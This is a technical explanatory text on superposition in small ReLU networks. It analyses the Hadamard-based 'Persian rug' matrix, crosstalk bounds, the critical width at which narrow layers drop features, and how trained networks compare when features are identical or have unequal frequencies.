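If the loss depends on the combined matrix W only through a gain, a bias and a crosstalk variance, a matrix built from a formula should do as well as trained weights once those three numbers are right. If training instead exploits particular entries of W, the formula should do worse. Cowsik and colleagues tested this with a matrix they call the Persian rug because a picture of it looks like one. Their picture shows 256 features in 40 dimensions. Training a network of that size adjusts 20,736 weights and biases, while the Persian rug leaves only the gain and the bias to fit.

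### The construction

Suppose n = 2^k and the features are numbered from 0 to n − 1 in k-digit binary. The entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hadamard matrix is 1 if the number of positions where i and j both have a 1 is even, and −1 if it is odd. For example, 011 and 110 share a 1 only in the middle position, so their entry is −1.

To build the rug, choose a set S of m rows of H and let

Rᵢⱼ = (1/m) Σ_{s∈S} Hᵢₛ Hₛⱼ

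The encoder consists of the chosen rows divided by √m, and the decoder is its transpose. Every entry of a feature's vector is therefore ±1/√m, so the vector is a corner of an m-dimensional cube. In the picture by Cowsik and colleagues, S is 40 of the 256 rows, chosen at random.

The definition above uses the parity of the bitwise AND of i and j, which is standard. The paper's formula uses the bitwise XOR, which must be a slip. The parity of i XOR j depends only on whether i and j have the same parity, so each entry would be a sign for i times a sign for j. All rows of H would then be equal up to sign, and R would have rank one however many rows S contained. The properties that Cowsik and colleagues later use, such as orthogonal rows, hold for the AND version.

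### Why it attains the crosstalk bound

Each diagonal entry of R is an average of m terms equal to (±1)², so it is 1. The remaining steps use the fact that different rows of H are orthogonal. Two different row indices s and t differ in some binary digit. Changing that digit of j changes the sign of HₛⱼHₜⱼ, so the n products cancel in pairs. The dot product of a row with itself is n.

Multiplying R by itself therefore gives

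R² = (n/m) R

so (m/n)R equals its own square. It is also symmetric, which makes it a projection onto an m-dimensional subspace. The i-th diagonal entry of R² is the sum of the squared entries in row i of R, so this sum is n/m. Subtracting the diagonal entry leaves n/m − 1, the smallest average that a layer of width m allows.

This argument works for every choice of S. *Frame multiplication theory and a vector-valued DFT and ambiguity function* (2017) describes the general principle that projecting an orthogonal basis onto a subspace gives a tight frame. Here the columns of H are the orthogonal basis, and keeping only the rows in S is the projection. When m = n, S contains every row and R is the identity.

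### One row determines all the others

The product HᵢₛHₛⱼ is 1 if s shares an even number of 1s with i XOR j, and −1 otherwise. The entry Rᵢⱼ therefore depends only on d = i XOR j:

Rᵢⱼ = r(d), where r(d) = (1/m) Σ_{s∈S} Hₛ_d

r(d) is the fraction of rows in S with a +1 in column d of H, minus the fraction with a −1. *Certifying the novelty of equichordal tight fusion frames* (2021) gives the general version, in which such overlaps are the Fourier transform of the chosen subset.

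As j runs through all the features, so does i XOR j. Row i therefore contains r(0), r(1), …, r(n − 1) in an order that depends on i, so all the rows are rearrangements of one another. *Toward the Classification of Biangular Harmonic Frames* (2016) shows more generally that in any frame built this way from a commutative group, every vector has the same distribution of overlaps with the others.

All features thus have exactly the same gain and crosstalk variance at any matrix size. Cowsik and colleagues say that the rug has the statistical symmetry in the limit of many features, and that one can check this numerically. The limit is needed only for the crosstalk to have a Gaussian shape.

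The off-diagonal entries of every row also have the same sum. This sum is −1 if S leaves out row 0 of H, whose entries are all 1, and n/m − 1 if S includes row 0. A common bias can offset either value. Leaving out row 0 gives an average overlap of −1/(n − 1), the lowest possible for n unit vectors. Guo and colleagues measured the same average in networks trained with vectors of equal length.

Relabelling every feature i as i XOR c, for any fixed c, leaves R unchanged. For any two features, one of these n relabellings maps the first to the second. The symmetry is exact, but it does not extend to all n! possible relabellings, because a narrow layer makes that impossible.

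The same rule produces the fractal pattern. If i and j have the same first digit, i XOR j starts with 0, and otherwise it starts with 1. The top-left and bottom-right quarters of R are therefore identical, and the other two quarters are identical to each other. Each quarter depends only on the XOR of the remaining digits, so it divides in the same way. If a rug with 256 features is divided into a 16 by 16 grid of tiles, only 16 of the tiles are different. The picture is also symmetric about both diagonals.

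The pattern is regular because the construction contains little randomness. Choosing 40 of 256 rows takes about 156 bits, which fits in five 32-bit numbers. By contrast, trained matrices of the same kind look like noise away from the diagonal.

### Eight features in three dimensions

For n = 8 and S = {001, 010, 100}, r(d) depends only on how many 1s d has. Each member of S contributes −1/3 to r(d) if d has a 1 in the same position as that member's 1, and 1/3 otherwise. The table shows the rug multiplied by 3 to avoid fractions.

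| | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 001 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 010 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| 011 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 101 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 110 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 111 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

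Off the diagonal, each row of R contains 1/3 three times, −1/3 three times and −1 once. The squares add up to 6/9 + 1 = 5/3, which is 8/3 − 1, as the bound requires.

The eight vectors are the corners of a cube, and the entry of −1 belongs to the opposite corner. Every member of S has exactly one 1, so each contributes −1/3 when d is 111, and the contributions sum to −1. This entry supplies 60 percent of the crosstalk variance, so the crosstalk on each output is far from Gaussian.

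### Choices of rows that fail

Now let S = {000, 001, 010, 011}, with eight features in four dimensions. Every member of S starts with 0, so the first digit of a feature's number does not affect its vector. The features therefore form four pairs with identical vectors, such as 000 and 100. Off the diagonal, each row of R has a single 1 and the rest zeros. The squares of these entries add up to 1 = 8/4 − 1, so this rug also attains the bound. This is again the extreme example of Borobia and colleagues, two copies of one orthonormal basis, and no decoder can separate the two features in a pair.

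The example extends to any S that is a subgroup, meaning that the XOR of any two members of S is also in S. If column d of H has a −1 for some s in S, pairing each member t with s XOR t makes the signs cancel, so r(d) is 0. If the column has no −1 in S, r(d) is 1, which happens for n/m values of d, including d = 0. The features therefore fall into m groups, each with n/m features that share one vector. *On the number of harmonic frames* (2016) shows that, for commutative groups in general, the vectors are all distinct only if the chosen elements generate the whole group, and otherwise each vector occurs equally often.

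The narrow layer then stores nothing except the total of each group. Since the features in a group are interchangeable, the best estimate of any one of them is the total divided by n/m. The loss per feature is

(1 − m/n) × variance of one feature

which is exactly the loss of the best linear network. The ReLU doesn't help, and neither would any more powerful decoder.

Adding features doesn't help either if n/m stays fixed. With n/m = 8, each output receives crosstalk from seven other features, whether there are a hundred features or a million. At p = 0.001, the crosstalk is exactly zero on 99.3 percent of inputs and is usually a full feature value on the rest. A Gaussian with the same variance would have a standard deviation of 0.048. The loss is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ per feature, compared with about 9 × 10⁻⁶ if the crosstalk were Gaussian.

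Dominating entries can also lower the loss. If S instead consists of all the rows whose number starts with 1, features that differ only in the first digit have opposite vectors. The table compares the losses already calculated for identical and antipodal pairs at p = 0.05 with the loss of a random rug of the same width, m = n/2, with n large enough for the crosstalk to be Gaussian.

| Rows in S | Main overlaps | Loss per feature |
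|---|---|---|
| Those starting with 0 | Identical pairs | 0.0080 |
| A random half | Many small ones | 0.0019 |
| Those starting with 1 | Antipodal pairs | 0.0004 |

All three matrices have the same gain in every row and the same crosstalk variance of 0.016, yet the highest loss is about 19 times the lowest. A rug has large overlaps unless every column of H except the first has nearly equal numbers of +1s and −1s in the rows in S.

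### Why a random choice works

For any d other than 0, column d of H has equal numbers of +1s and −1s. If S is random, r(d) is the average of m signs drawn from this column without replacement. It has mean zero and a standard deviation of

√((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that r(d) is larger than τ in absolute value is at most 2e^(−mτ²/2). Adding up these probabilities over all columns shows that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every off-diagonal entry is at most

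√(2 log(2n/ε)/m)

This goes to zero as n grows with n/m fixed. The quantity Λ, which measures whether a few entries dominate a row, is at most the largest off-diagonal entry divided by √(n/m − 1), so it also goes to zero. With p fixed, the crosstalk of a random rug is therefore Gaussian in the limit, and we don't have to rely on a numerical check.

For 256 features in 40 dimensions, the off-diagonal entries are multiples of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The largest overlap is typically around 0.4, which is noticeable, but it is one of 255 in its row, and Λ is only about 0.1.

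The same distinction appears in the support-recovery theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, which requires low coherence (the largest overlap) as well as a nearly tight frame. A subgroup rug has a coherence of 1 whenever m is less than n, so the theorem's upper limit on p is negative. A random rug meets the condition once m is much larger than the cube of log n.

A few special choices of S make all the overlaps equal in size. *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021) explains that this happens when S is a difference set, in which every nonzero element of the group is the difference of two members equally often. (For binary numbers, the difference is the XOR.) One example has 16 features in six dimensions:

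S = {0011, 0111, 1011, 1100, 1101, 1110}

The matrix's off-diagonal entries are all 1/3 or −1/3. Difference sets are rare because n − 1 must divide m(m − 1). None exists for n = 256 and m = 40, because 255 does not divide 1,560.

The extra evenness matters for the hand-built vectors in Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's lower bound for odd powers. They used finite fields because the largest overlap in direct random constructions is too big by a factor of about √(log m). The ReLU model's average squared error doesn't depend on such a strict limit on overlap, since a few overlaps of three standard deviations hardly change the distribution of a sum with many active terms.

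### Comparison with trained networks

Cowsik and colleagues fitted the rug's gain and bias numerically and plotted its loss against the width ratio, along with the losses of trained networks and of the best linear network. The curves for the rug and the trained networks nearly coincided. The rug's loss could have been higher if training had found a useful arrangement of individual entries, or lower if training had stopped far from the minimum crosstalk.

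Guo and colleagues ran a similar test with random directions instead of a Hadamard matrix. They gave each of 10,000 features a random vector, kept its direction fixed, and trained only one common length and one common bias. With 50 features active on average, the loss curve followed the same trend as a fully trained network's and had a similar bend. The match should be less close than a rug's in wide layers, because random vectors have more crosstalk than a tight frame. The variance of the crosstalk is 1 percent higher with 100 dimensions and 11 percent higher with 1,000.

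A small difference between the rug and trained weights should also remain when m/n isn't small. The overlaps in a random rug are almost symmetric around zero, so its crosstalk lacks the lighter positive tail that Guo and colleagues found after training.

### What equal loss proves

The comparison is good evidence that a network can reach the trained loss without the detailed pattern of trained weights. The rug has a completely different pattern, and a random rug's pattern depends on which rows S happens to contain. Cowsik and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that trained networks learn the optimal symmetric algorithm.

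The word "optimal" is too strong at some widths. Antipodal pairs are also symmetric, since every feature has the same gain, bias and crosstalk variance, and at m = n/2 and p = 0.05 their loss is less than a quarter of a random rug's. A trained network that only matches a random rug in this setting has therefore not found the best weights. The claim of optimality holds among solutions whose crosstalk is Gaussian.

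Equal loss is also weak evidence that the trained weights are symmetric, especially in narrow layers, where every solution performs badly. In the Gaussian approximation with 10,000 features, 50 active on average, and 100 dimensions, the best solution that treats all features alike has a loss about 5 percent below that of always outputting zero. A solution that represents only about 30 percent of the features and drops the rest has a loss about 13 percent below that baseline. These two solutions look much the same on a plot where the loss falls from its maximum almost to zero. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the fully trained network did drop features at widths below about 350, while the network with frozen directions had to keep them all, yet their loss curves had a similar shape. Showing that trained weights treat features alike therefore requires measuring the weights themselves.

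Research on other small networks gives a further reason to look at the weights. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine the elements of a finite group. They found structure in these networks that earlier explanations had missed.

The loss is an average over the training distribution, so two networks with the same loss can make different errors on the same input, because the crosstalk on an output depends on which features are active and how their vectors overlap. When features fire independently, the loss averages over these combinations. If features i and j often fired together, the particular entry Rᵢⱼ would affect the loss, and a rug could do better or worse than trained weights depending on how its rows were numbered.

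## Training experiments with identical features

Two groups have trained networks on many identical features and measured the resulting weights. Cowsik and colleagues found that the weights treat the features more and more alike as n grows. Guo and colleagues found that narrow networks drop some features, even when there are 10,000 features. The two results can't both hold for the same networks, because a dropped feature has a gain near zero, unlike the features the network keeps.

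### How uniform trained weights become

Cowsik and colleagues trained networks over a grid of firing probabilities p and width ratios ρ, for three values of n between 128 and 8,192. For each network, they measured how much the diagonal entries of W, the biases and the sums of squared off-diagonal entries vary from row to row. They also recorded the largest Λ in any row, which shows whether a few entries dominate that row.

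In the example with n = 512 and p = 4.5 percent, the diagonal entries are 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases are −0.18 ± 0.01, with ± showing one standard deviation.

At n = 128, some networks were much less uniform. The diagonal entries varied most when p and ρ were both small, and the biases showed a similar pattern. Cowsik and colleagues expect the two to vary together because a row with a larger gain needs a more negative bias. The most uniform networks had p near 0.1 and half as many dimensions as features. Only networks with large p had a small Λ.

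All of these differences shrank as n increased. The diagonal entries became more uniform everywhere on the grid, and the biases generally did too. At n = 8,192, the crosstalk variance was nearly the same in every row, and Λ was approaching zero for all the networks.

Cowsik and colleagues suggest that the spread is large at n = 128 because the matrix is small. When few features are active, the crosstalk on an output depends on a handful of entries of W, which can differ a lot between rows. With n = 128 and p = 0.01, for example, only 1.3 features are active on average. If this is the whole explanation, the spread should disappear in large networks at any fixed p and ρ.

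### Networks that drop identical features

Guo and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 identical features, of which 50 were active on average. Their decoder is the transpose of the encoder, so the gain of a feature is the squared length of its vector. Every vector started with length 1 and a random direction, and every bias started at zero.

In narrow layers, the trained vectors formed two groups. The vectors of represented features had lengths of order 1, and the others had almost vanished. Within each group, the lengths were nearly equal, and so were the biases. As the layer became wider, more features were represented, until every feature had a vector of about the same length.

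To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use the participation ratio

r = (Σᵢ aᵢ)² / Σᵢ aᵢ²

where aᵢ is the gain of feature i. If r features have equal gains and the rest have none, this formula gives exactly r. In their narrow networks, r was well below n but always above m, so these networks used superposition while leaving features out.

The fraction r/n rose continuously to 1, and the curve of loss against width bent at about the same width. Guo and colleagues call this a continuous phase transition. The two groups merge into one at the critical width m*. The transition is sharp only in the many-feature limit.

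Across ten random seeds, r/n and the loss varied too little to see on the plots. Training for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 didn't change the results.

Even so, training could drop a feature by accident. If the feature's vector is very short and its bias is negative, its output is zero on every input, and its own error no longer produces a gradient that could bring it back. The biases of the dropped features do show this effect. Training typically left them negative, although a slightly positive bias would be best because always outputting the mean is a little better than outputting zero. Showing that dropping features is more than an accident of training requires comparing the losses of the two kinds of solution.

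### Deriving the critical width

In the two-group approximation of Guo and colleagues, the network represents a fraction f = r/n of the features and drops the rest. The represented features have the smallest crosstalk variance that the width allows. Dropped features cause no crosstalk, so the represented ones have the same loss as in a network with only r features.

If v is the value of an active feature, with variance σ_v², a dropped feature costs about pE[v²]. For a represented feature, we can use the large-width formula from the theory of the loss, with r in place of n. The loss per feature is then

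L(f) = 2σ_v² f² (p²/ρ) log(1/p) + (1 − f) pE[v²]

The first term contains f² because representing more features increases both the number of features that suffer crosstalk and the amount of crosstalk on each. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

f = ρE[v²] / (4σ_v² p log(1/p))

if this is below 1. Otherwise, the best choice is to represent every feature.

Guo and colleagues used values uniform on [0, 2], for which E[v²] is 4/3 and σ_v² is 1/3. The factor 4σ_v² then cancels E[v²], and f reaches 1 at

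m* ≈ pn log(1/p)

With 50 active features out of 10,000, this is 50 × log 200, or about 265 dimensions.

In terms of m*, the loss on the two sides of the transition is

L = pE[v²] × (1 − m/(2m*)) for m below m*

L = pE[v²] × m*/(2m) for m above m*

The loss is therefore pE[v²]/2 at the critical width, half the loss of a network that always outputs zero. The slopes of the two expressions also agree there, so the curve has no kink. Below m*, most of the error comes from dropped features and is proportional to the number of active features. Well above m*, the error grows roughly as the square of that number.

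Representing a feature adds crosstalk to all the others, and at the optimum this added error is as large as the feature's own error. Without counting this crosstalk, a network would keep a feature as soon as the feature's own error was smaller when represented than when dropped, and the critical width would be only m*/2.

### A more accurate estimate

The large-width formula is not very accurate near the transition, where σ is above 0.2 for values between 0 and 1. A more general argument requires only Gaussian crosstalk and many active represented features.

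In that case, the error of a represented feature depends only on p and on k = r/m, the number of represented features per dimension. Let S(k) be the amount by which this error is lower than that of a dropped feature. All the represented features together then lower the total error by

r × S(k) = m × k × S(k)

The value of k that maximises kS(k) doesn't depend on m, so the best network represents the same number of features per dimension as its width grows, until it represents them all. Until then, each extra dimension lowers the total error by the same amount, and the represented features keep the same gain, bias and crosstalk variance.

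For p = 0.005 and uniform values, minimising the three-number loss numerically gives k ≈ 29.5. Each dimension removes 13 to 14 features' worth of error, compared with at most one for a linear decoder. The critical width is 10,000/29.5, or about 340, and the loss there is 52 percent of the loss from always outputting zero. This width agrees well with the experiments, in which Guo and colleagues treat networks with 350 or more dimensions as fully representing the features.

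The same argument shows that the ReLU's error is a concave function of a feature's share of the dimensions when that share is small. As the share increases from zero, the error falls slowly at first and then much faster. It is therefore better to give some features a useful share and the others nothing than to give all features equal shares, which would be best if the function were convex.

### How far the formula for the critical width holds

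Guo and colleagues fixed n at 10,000 and varied the number of active features. When they divided the widths by pn log(1/p), the transition points nearly coincided, so the formula describes how the critical width depends on sparsity. The researchers don't rely on the constant in front of it.

In fact, the constant gives the wrong trend when the spread of feature values changes. In general, the leading term is

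m* ≈ (4σ_v²/E[v²]) × pn log(1/p)

which goes to zero if all active features have the same value. In the experiments, with 16 active features on average, the critical width instead increased as the values became more alike. Evaluating the two-group loss numerically does reproduce this trend. The leading term contains only the error from distorted active values, which a higher gain can correct completely if the values are all equal. The remaining errors then determine the critical width.

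The measured number of features per dimension also varies below the transition, peaking near the critical width. Guo and colleagues say that a constant value would require log(1/p) to be much greater than 1, which they can't achieve in an experiment. The small number of active features probably contributes too. With 50 dimensions and 29.5 features per dimension, only about 7 represented features are active on average, so the crosstalk variance varies a lot between inputs.

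Above the transition, the lighter positive tail of trained crosstalk makes the loss slightly lower than the Gaussian formula predicts. To test whether this advantage lasts, Guo and colleagues trained networks of increasing size with all vectors held at the same length, and extrapolated the loss to infinite n at fixed p and ρ. As p decreased, the extrapolated losses approached the Gaussian prediction.

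The critical width equals the width that compressed sensing needs, up to a constant. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' theorem for a single thresholding step gives a similar scaling. Guo and colleagues conclude that full representation stops being worthwhile at about the width where a single thresholding step stops working.

The widths agree only in how they scale. For 10,000 features, with 50 active on average and a failure probability of 10 percent, the theorem requires about 4,900 dimensions even if the coherence is zero. The theorem requires every output to identify its feature correctly, while at the critical width the network still makes half the error of a network that outputs nothing.

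Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's construction for odd powers also drops features when too many are active, but they don't prove that the best weights have this form.

### Features that are identical but not independent

Identical features don't have to fire independently. Guo and colleagues also drew the number of active features from a chosen distribution and then picked that many features at random. Relabelling the features still leaves the data unchanged, but the features are now correlated.

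In their main example, 20 of the 10,000 features were active on average. They varied the variance of this number between 0 and 200; for independent features it is about 20. The transition occurred throughout this range, but it moved to larger widths as the variance increased. Inputs with many active features have much more crosstalk, and the same bias has to work for both these inputs and those with almost no active features.

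Above the critical width, the loss at first grew roughly in proportion to the variance. Below that width, the loss hardly changed, because most of it came from dropped features, whose error depends only on how often each one fires.

Moderate correlation of this kind makes full representation harder, but this trend can't continue indefinitely. If all the features always fired together with the same value, a single dimension would be enough to reproduce every input.

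### Why small networks can't explain the difference

For fixed p, the critical width is a fixed fraction of n, so making the network larger at the same p and ρ doesn't move it across the transition. The table gives the critical ratio, calculated from the leading term and by numerically minimising the Gaussian loss, and the corresponding critical widths for the smallest and largest networks of Cowsik and colleagues.

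| p | p log(1/p) | Numerical critical ratio | Critical width, n = 128 | Critical width, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 4 | 280 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.058 | 7 | 470 |
| 0.045 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 21 | 1,300 |

The Gaussian theory isn't reliable at n = 128, where between 0.6 and 6 features are active on average for these values of p. Cowsik and colleagues' explanation is plausible for networks of that size. At n = 8,192, between 41 and 369 features are active on average, and the theory should work much better. At that size, it predicts that the spread remains below the critical ratio.

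At p = 0.045 and half the critical width, about half the diagonal entries should be near 1.1 and the rest near zero, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.56. This is more than 50 times the spread in the example with 512 features, and it should be easy to see when the diagonal entries are measured.

We can't use that example to decide which study is right, because its layer is too wide. The three-number theory gives a bias of about −0.5 at the critical width for p = 0.045. The example's bias of only −0.18 implies much less crosstalk and roughly half as many dimensions as features. Both studies predict uniform weights for a layer that wide.

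A small Λ doesn't rule out dropped features either. Dropping half the features halves the number of nonzero entries in each represented row, which raises Λ only by a factor of about 1.4, so Λ still goes to zero as n grows. The conflict is over the diagonal entries, biases and crosstalk variances of large networks with small width ratios.

### Differences between the two experiments

Cowsik and colleagues used feature values in [0, 1], and Guo and colleagues used values in [0, 2]. Doubling all the feature values doubles the best biases and quadruples the loss, but leaves the weights W and the critical width unchanged.

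A more important difference is that Cowsik and colleagues trained a separate decoder instead of using the transpose of the encoder. Both types of network have the same minimum crosstalk variance and can drop a feature equally well, so their best solutions have the same loss and critical width in the Gaussian approximation. A separate decoder could still change which solution training finds.

The training procedures also differed in several ways:

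| | Cowsik and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per batch | 1,024 | n |
| Length of training | Until the average loss stops falling | 30,000 steps |
| Check on length | Last 100 batches compared with the 100 before | Further runs of up to 50,000 steps |

Cowsik and colleagues' stopping rule could end training early. With about 50 active features in a narrow layer, the error varies by about 20 percent from one input to another, so an average over 100 batches of 1,024 inputs has a random error of about 0.06 percent. If the loss is falling by less than this every 100 steps, chance largely determines whether training continues. Training might stop while a network's features are still slowly separating into two groups.

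A symmetric solution can also be a local minimum even when another solution has a lower loss. For p = 0.005, n = 10,000 and widths between about 200 and 340, the error is a convex function of a feature's share of the dimensions. Moving a small part of one feature's share to the others then raises the loss, but moving the whole share lowers it. A network at the symmetric solution would therefore have to pass through a higher loss to drop a feature.

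The networks of Guo and colleagues also started with vectors of equal length, but they still separated into two groups. However, their starting point was not yet a symmetric minimum, because all the biases were zero. Different starting values and step sizes could therefore lead two networks to different solutions for the same data.

The training method can strongly affect how many features a network keeps. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 features of unequal frequency and a transposed decoder, varying only the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all the vectors, while the negative weight decay they also tried pulls each one towards length 1. Depending on the weight decay, the fraction of features with vectors longer than 1/2 ranged from about m/n to nearly 1. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, so it isn't the reason their networks dropped features. Cowsik and colleagues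 don't mention using any.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to train networks with separate decoders at n = 8,192 and p = 0.045, with about 660 dimensions, half the predicted critical width. A histogram of the diagonal entries would show whether they form one group or two. The existing networks of Cowsik and colleagues could provide this evidence if their grid includes enough points below the critical ratio, a region that is narrow when p is small.

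If the histogram showed one group, the loss would help determine whether training had found the best solution. At this width, the Gaussian approximation predicts a loss about 5 percent lower for two groups than for one. At p = 0.005, also at half the critical width, the difference is about 8 percent. These differences are small, but much larger than the random error in a loss averaged over many samples.

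Training should also start from both kinds of solution. If a symmetric network stays symmetric while one that starts with dropped features reaches a lower loss, the uniform weights are only a local minimum. If the network with dropped features recovers them and its loss falls, the two-group theory is wrong for separate decoders. Repeating Guo and colleagues' experiment with the other team's batch size and stopping rule would show whether those choices matter.

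For now, the evidence favours the view that narrow layers drop features. Guo and colleagues found that the number of features their networks represented agreed well with the number that minimises the theoretical loss, which would be unlikely if features were dropped by accident. The loss comparison also applies to separate decoders. The theory predicts uniform weights above the critical width, as Cowsik and colleagues measured, but their claim that uniformity emerges everywhere on the grid needs a direct check at widths below it.

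## Training experiments with unequal features

Real features differ in how often they fire, how much their errors matter and which other features they occur with. Much of the symmetric theory still holds when features differ in frequency and importance, because the loss is still an average of one error per output, and each error still depends on three numbers. Less of it holds when features are correlated, because correlation can make a feature's crosstalk depend on the feature's own value.

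### Symmetry within classes

Suppose the features fall into large classes whose members share the same firing probability and distribution of values. Relabelling the members of one class leaves the data unchanged, so the weights can have the statistical symmetry within each class. Each class then has its own gain, bias and crosstalk variance. This is inferred from the theory for identical features and has not been established for the ReLU model. A class could also split into represented and dropped members, as identical features do in narrow layers.

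In *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods*, Shevchenko, Kögler and colleagues (2022) find a related result with a similar structure for Gaussian data whose variances come in blocks. Their encoder applies a nonlinear function, such as taking the sign, and their decoder is linear. When the decoder is proportional to the encoder's transpose, the best weights have the same block structure as the data and fill the blocks in order, starting with the largest variance. In simulations, gradient descent reached their bound even with a separate decoder. Their data aren't sparse, so the result doesn't apply directly to sparse features.

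*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves for the superposition model, under a simplifying assumption, that every feature's vector lies in one eigenspace of the sum of outer products, and that the vectors in each eigenspace form a tight frame. Different eigenspaces are orthogonal, so there is no crosstalk between them. If each class had its own eigenspace, each class would be a separate symmetric problem with its own width.

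### How classes would share the dimensions

The earlier calculation of the least possible crosstalk needs only one change when frequencies differ. We multiply each feature's vector by the standard deviation of that feature's value before computing its leverage hᵢ, which is its share of a dimension. With the best decoder, the crosstalk variance is then

σᵢ² = Var(xᵢ) × (1/hᵢ − 1)

The leverages still add up to m. If the features are rare and their active values are uniform on [0, 1], the leading term for a wide enough layer gives feature i an error of

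(pᵢ²/6) × log(1/pᵢ) × (1/hᵢ − 1)

The total is smallest when hᵢ is proportional to pᵢ√log(1/pᵢ), so a feature's share of the dimensions should be nearly proportional to how often it fires.

One example has 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, with 100 features active on average. Half of the features fire 19 times as often as the other half.

| | Frequent class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Firing probability | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
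| Leverage per feature | 0.188 | 0.012 |
| Dimensions for the whole class | 9,400 | 600 |
| Standard deviation of crosstalk, σ | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Threshold, in units of σ | 3.5 | 4.3 |

The two classes receive almost the same crosstalk but need different biases. Vectors in random directions give every feature about the same crosstalk, so they come close to this division without adjustment. The predicted loss is about 15 percent lower than for 100,000 identical features with p = 0.001.

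Giving each class its own subspace would produce the same crosstalk variances as mixing the classes. But only five rare features are active on average, which is too few for their crosstalk to be close to Gaussian in a separate subspace.

Importance has a different effect from frequency. If the loss counts one class's errors four times as heavily, the relative leverage of that class's features doubles, which roughly halves their relative crosstalk variance. Their best gain and bias for a given amount of crosstalk don't change. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 80 features in 20 dimensions, each feature 10 percent less important than the one before. The networks represented more of the less important features as the data became sparser.

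### Power-law frequencies

Guo and colleagues tested unequal frequencies by making the firing probability of the i-th most frequent feature proportional to i^(−ε). They used 10,000 features with 10 active on average. With ε = 0.2, the most frequent feature fires about five times as often as the average, and the rarest about 0.8 times as often.

The networks still dropped features in narrow layers and represented all of them in wide ones. Frequent features were more likely to be represented, and the lengths of the represented vectors now varied with frequency. As ε increased, the critical width rose and the loss fell.

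The critical width rises because dropping a rare feature adds little error, so the network includes the rarest features last. Rare features also need less space, which reduces the advantage of frequent ones. In the class calculation, a dimension can reduce the error by at most about 1/(6 log(1/p)), which is 0.027 for the frequent class in the example and 0.018 for the rare class.

To predict the loss, Guo and colleagues first extended their two-group theory by representing the r most frequent features and giving them all the same gain, bias and crosstalk variance. This reproduces the rise in the critical width, but in wide layers it predicts the loss doesn't depend on ε. The error of feature i is (1 − pᵢ)L_off + pᵢL_on, which is linear in pᵢ if L_off and L_on are the same for every feature, so averaging over the features leaves only the mean firing probability.

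Guo and colleagues correct this by letting each feature have its own vector length, bias and leverage. They expand the loss around the symmetric solution for small deviations δpᵢ from the mean firing probability. The first-order terms cancel because the symmetric solution is already optimal, the deviations add up to zero, and the leverages must still add up to m. The second-order terms give

L ≈ L₀ − c Σᵢ δpᵢ²

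where L₀ is the loss for identical features. The constant c is positive because the error has no δpᵢ² term of its own, while adjusting the three quantities to suit each feature can only lower the loss.

The expansion also predicts the direction of each adjustment. At all the settings that Guo and colleagues tested, a more frequent feature should have more leverage, less crosstalk, a shorter vector and a less negative bias. The shorter vector and less negative bias don't by themselves show that crosstalk is lower, because a frequent feature has a lower threshold even when its crosstalk is the same as that of other features, and a smaller downward shift needs less gain to compensate for it.

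In the trained networks, vector length, bias and leverage changed in the predicted directions at every width tested. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the squared overlaps of each feature also closely matched its leverage. But the measured changes were smaller than the expansion predicted and weren't linear in pᵢ.

This is expected because the expansion requires ε log n to be much less than 1, but this is 1.8 when ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000. The formula for crosstalk also assumes that a feature's overlaps are spread evenly over frequent and rare features. Suppose half the features never fired and had vectors crowded into a few dimensions. The formula would then give the other half only about half of their true crosstalk variance, because it would average in features that cause no crosstalk. The expansion is therefore quantitatively accurate only when the features are slightly unequal.

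The class calculation suggests that moderate inequality has a small effect on the loss. For 10,000 features with 10 active, in a layer that is narrow but wide enough to represent them all, it predicts that the loss falls by less than 1 percent for ε = 0.2 and by about 5 percent for ε = 0.5. Both figures assume Gaussian crosstalk, which is a rough approximation with 10 active features.

The distinction between represented and dropped features disappears as ε grows. Guo and colleagues tested larger values of ε with one active feature on average, because otherwise the most frequent feature would need a firing probability above 1. The two groups remained distinct up to about ε = 1, but at ε = 2 the vector lengths varied continuously with frequency, even in narrow layers.

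### Strong and weak superposition

Liu and colleagues compared two values of weight decay. A value of −1 gave what they call strong superposition, with all the vectors near length 1. A value of 0.1 gave weak superposition, with only about m features represented.

For strong superposition, they fitted the loss as proportional to 1/m^γ, using widths from 8 to 1,024, and obtained exponents close to 1 for three very different frequency distributions:

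| Firing probability of feature i | Fitted exponent γ |
|---|---|
| Proportional to e^(−i/400) | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Proportional to i^(−1.2) | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Proportional to n − i | 0.89 ± 0.05 |

The loss depended much more on the feature frequencies under weak superposition. Almost all the error came from dropped features, so the loss was proportional to their total firing probability. If pᵢ is proportional to i^(−α) with α above 1, and the network represents the m most frequent features, this total probability falls as m^(−(α−1)). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 percent, compared with 50 percent when the loss is inversely proportional to the width.

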